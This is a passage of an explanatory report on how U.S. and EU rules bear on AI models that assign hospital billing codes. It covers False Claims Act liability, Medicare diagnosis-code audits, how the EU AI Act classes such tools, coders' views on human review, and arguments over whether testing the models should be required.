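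In July 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how excluded software affects patient safety. The request covered managing changes to the software and watching for overreliance, both of which matter for coding. The comments will inform a report that the agency must publish every two years. The request doesn't create a duty to monitor a coding model.

### False claims and what a hospital knows

The U.S. Code's *False claims* section, the core of the False Claims Act, makes anyone who knowingly presents a false claim to the federal government liable for three times the damage plus a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, before adjustment for inflation. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and "reckless disregard of the truth or falsity of the information". The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud.

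In the earlier colon-surgery example, a false anaemia code added $5,911 to the bill. If a court found that the hospital had acted knowingly, the hospital would owe $17,733 in damages and a penalty of at least $5,000, before adjusting for inflation. A hundred such claims would cost more than $2.2 million. Private citizens can also sue on the government's behalf, so a coder who had warned managers about the model could bring the case.

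A wrong code alone does not make a hospital liable. A hospital that tested its model, audited the results and corrected the errors it found has a good argument that a remaining error was an honest mistake. A hospital that billed without checking, or kept billing after an audit showed a serious problem, faces a much greater risk of liability. The statute doesn't mention AI or specify how much checking is enough.

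Monitoring can therefore be legally awkward, because an audit can give the hospital knowledge it didn't have before. Deliberate ignorance also counts as knowledge, which matters because managers might prefer not to look. Knowingly and improperly avoiding repayment of an overpayment is itself a violation. A court may reduce the damages from triple to double if the hospital cooperates fully and reports what it knows within 30 days, before it learns of an investigation and before any case begins.

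The government has recently pursued large cases over diagnosis codes. Parduhn (2026), in *Humana-owned Villages Health agrees to $542M settlement for overbilling Medicare*, reports that the Justice Department accused a Florida medical group of fabricating codes from 2020 to 2024. Fabrication is very different from a model's mistake, but the case shows that providers as well as insurers can end up paying. The American Hospital Association (2026) cites one insurer's settlement with the Justice Department in March 2026 and a Massachusetts lawsuit against another in May.

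### Medicare audits of diagnosis codes

Medicare audits the records behind the diagnoses that raise its payments to private plans. The plans are responsible for the codes but must get the evidence from hospitals and doctors. For the latest round, CMS's *Payment Year 2024 Medicare Advantage Contract-Specific RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) requires a plan to submit a signed record from a face-to-face visit for each group of diagnoses under audit. A model might infer anaemia or kidney failure from a laboratory value, but that value alone would not meet the requirement.

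The audit samples between 35 and 200 members for most contracts. CMS draws them from the quarter of eligible members whose risk scores it expects to fall most when their codes are checked. This finds overpayments efficiently, but it can't measure how accurate the codes are on average and isn't designed to find missing ones.

Whether CMS can bill a plan for overpayments extrapolated from a small sample is still in dispute. Suppose CMS samples 200 members from a group of 40,000 and finds an average overpayment of $400. The plan would owe $80,000 for the sample alone, or $16 million if CMS applied the average to the whole group. A federal court struck down the 2023 rule on extrapolation in 2025, and the government has appealed. CMS designed the current audits to calculate extrapolated amounts but hasn't decided whether to collect them.

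The audits are also slow. The current round covers 2023 visits, and plans have until February 5, 2027 to submit records. In a CMS memo to the plans, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, Ferraina (2026) acknowledges that the last significant recovery was for payment year 2007, although federal estimates put overpayments at about $17 billion a year. CMS is trying to catch up, and its *Medicare Advantage (MA) Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) Audit Schedule* lists new rounds starting in January and April 2027. The health department's inspector general audits plans separately. *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Parduhn, 2026) reports almost $180 million in overpayments to two plans over two years.

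CMS's *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers* explains that plans must keep records for ten years, and that this duty extends to their contracted providers. A vendor may retire a model before an auditor asks about a code it assigned, so hospitals should record which model, prompt and code edition produced each code, and which words in the medical record supported it.

### How the EU's AI Act classes coding tools

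The AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. It can be a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess for safety, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. Or its intended purpose can match a use listed in Annex III of the Act.

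Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. The European Commission treats the list of uses within these areas as exhaustive, and turning a discharge summary into billing codes is not on it. The closest listed uses are deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and assessing risk or setting prices in life and health insurance. A tool that only codes completed stays is therefore probably not high-risk.

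That could change if someone builds the coding model into a larger system. The draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If an insurer used one model to code a patient's records and a second program to set her premium from the codes, the combination could be high-risk. Adding a human reviewer wouldn't be enough to change that. The draft does allow exemptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks if the system doesn't profile people.

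The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026. There is time to adapt because, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

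### What the coding profession says about human review

American coders' organisations support AI with human involvement, but their statements do not specify how much. AHIMA (2026), the association of health information professionals, encouraged CMS to work with hospitals, insurers and vendors on digital tools, including AI "with appropriate human oversight". That phrase could mean that a coder reads every code or that someone audits a small sample each month.

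The term "autonomous coding" is clearer. AAPC's *Navigate New Era of Coding With This Foundation* quotes a speaker at the association's 2025 conference who defined it as coding with no human intervention. The speaker's definition doesn't commit AAPC to supporting the practice. Keisha Downes, who oversees coding operations at the hospital group Beth Israel Lahey Health, thinks fully hands-off processing is unrealistic. She called the term "a misnomer" in an interview with Gale (2025).

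CMS has been more specific about its own work. It promises in Ferraina's memo that certified human coders will make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding, and that it will fully test its planned AI tool before using it in audits. These promises apply when the government checks codes, not when hospitals first assign them.

### What no rule demands, and whether one should

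None of these rules requires a hospital to test a billing model on its own records, have two people build the answer key, or check the model's confidence scores. They also don't require a new test when the vendor changes the model, or an audit of stays that nobody reviewed. The False Claims Act gives hospitals a reason to do some of this, but it doesn't specify which checks to do, and it covers only claims on federal money.

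One reason for a requirement is that a hospital can profit from excess codes at others' expense. Audits happen years later and focus on overpayments, so they do little about missed diagnoses or false entries in patients' records. Another reason is that a faulty update can introduce the same error on the same day at every hospital that uses the model, whereas a coder who misunderstands a guideline affects one hospital.

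Hospitals can object that nobody makes them test human coders this way, although people also make many errors. If a rule made software expensive to adopt, some hospitals would keep a slower and less accurate process. The burden would be greatest for small hospitals, which have fewer coders to spare for a large test. Vendors could do the testing for them, but the results might not hold at each hospital. Insurers' claim software can also make costly errors, and a rule that covered only hospitals would leave it untested.

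These objections are stronger against approval before sale than against regular audits. Approval would apply to a version that the vendor may replace within months. If hospitals had to recode a small random sample every quarter and keep the results for auditors, the checks would cover whatever version each hospital was using. The same rule could apply to human coding, which would supply the comparison that hospitals now lack. Small hospitals could pool their samples, but each would learn less about its own records.
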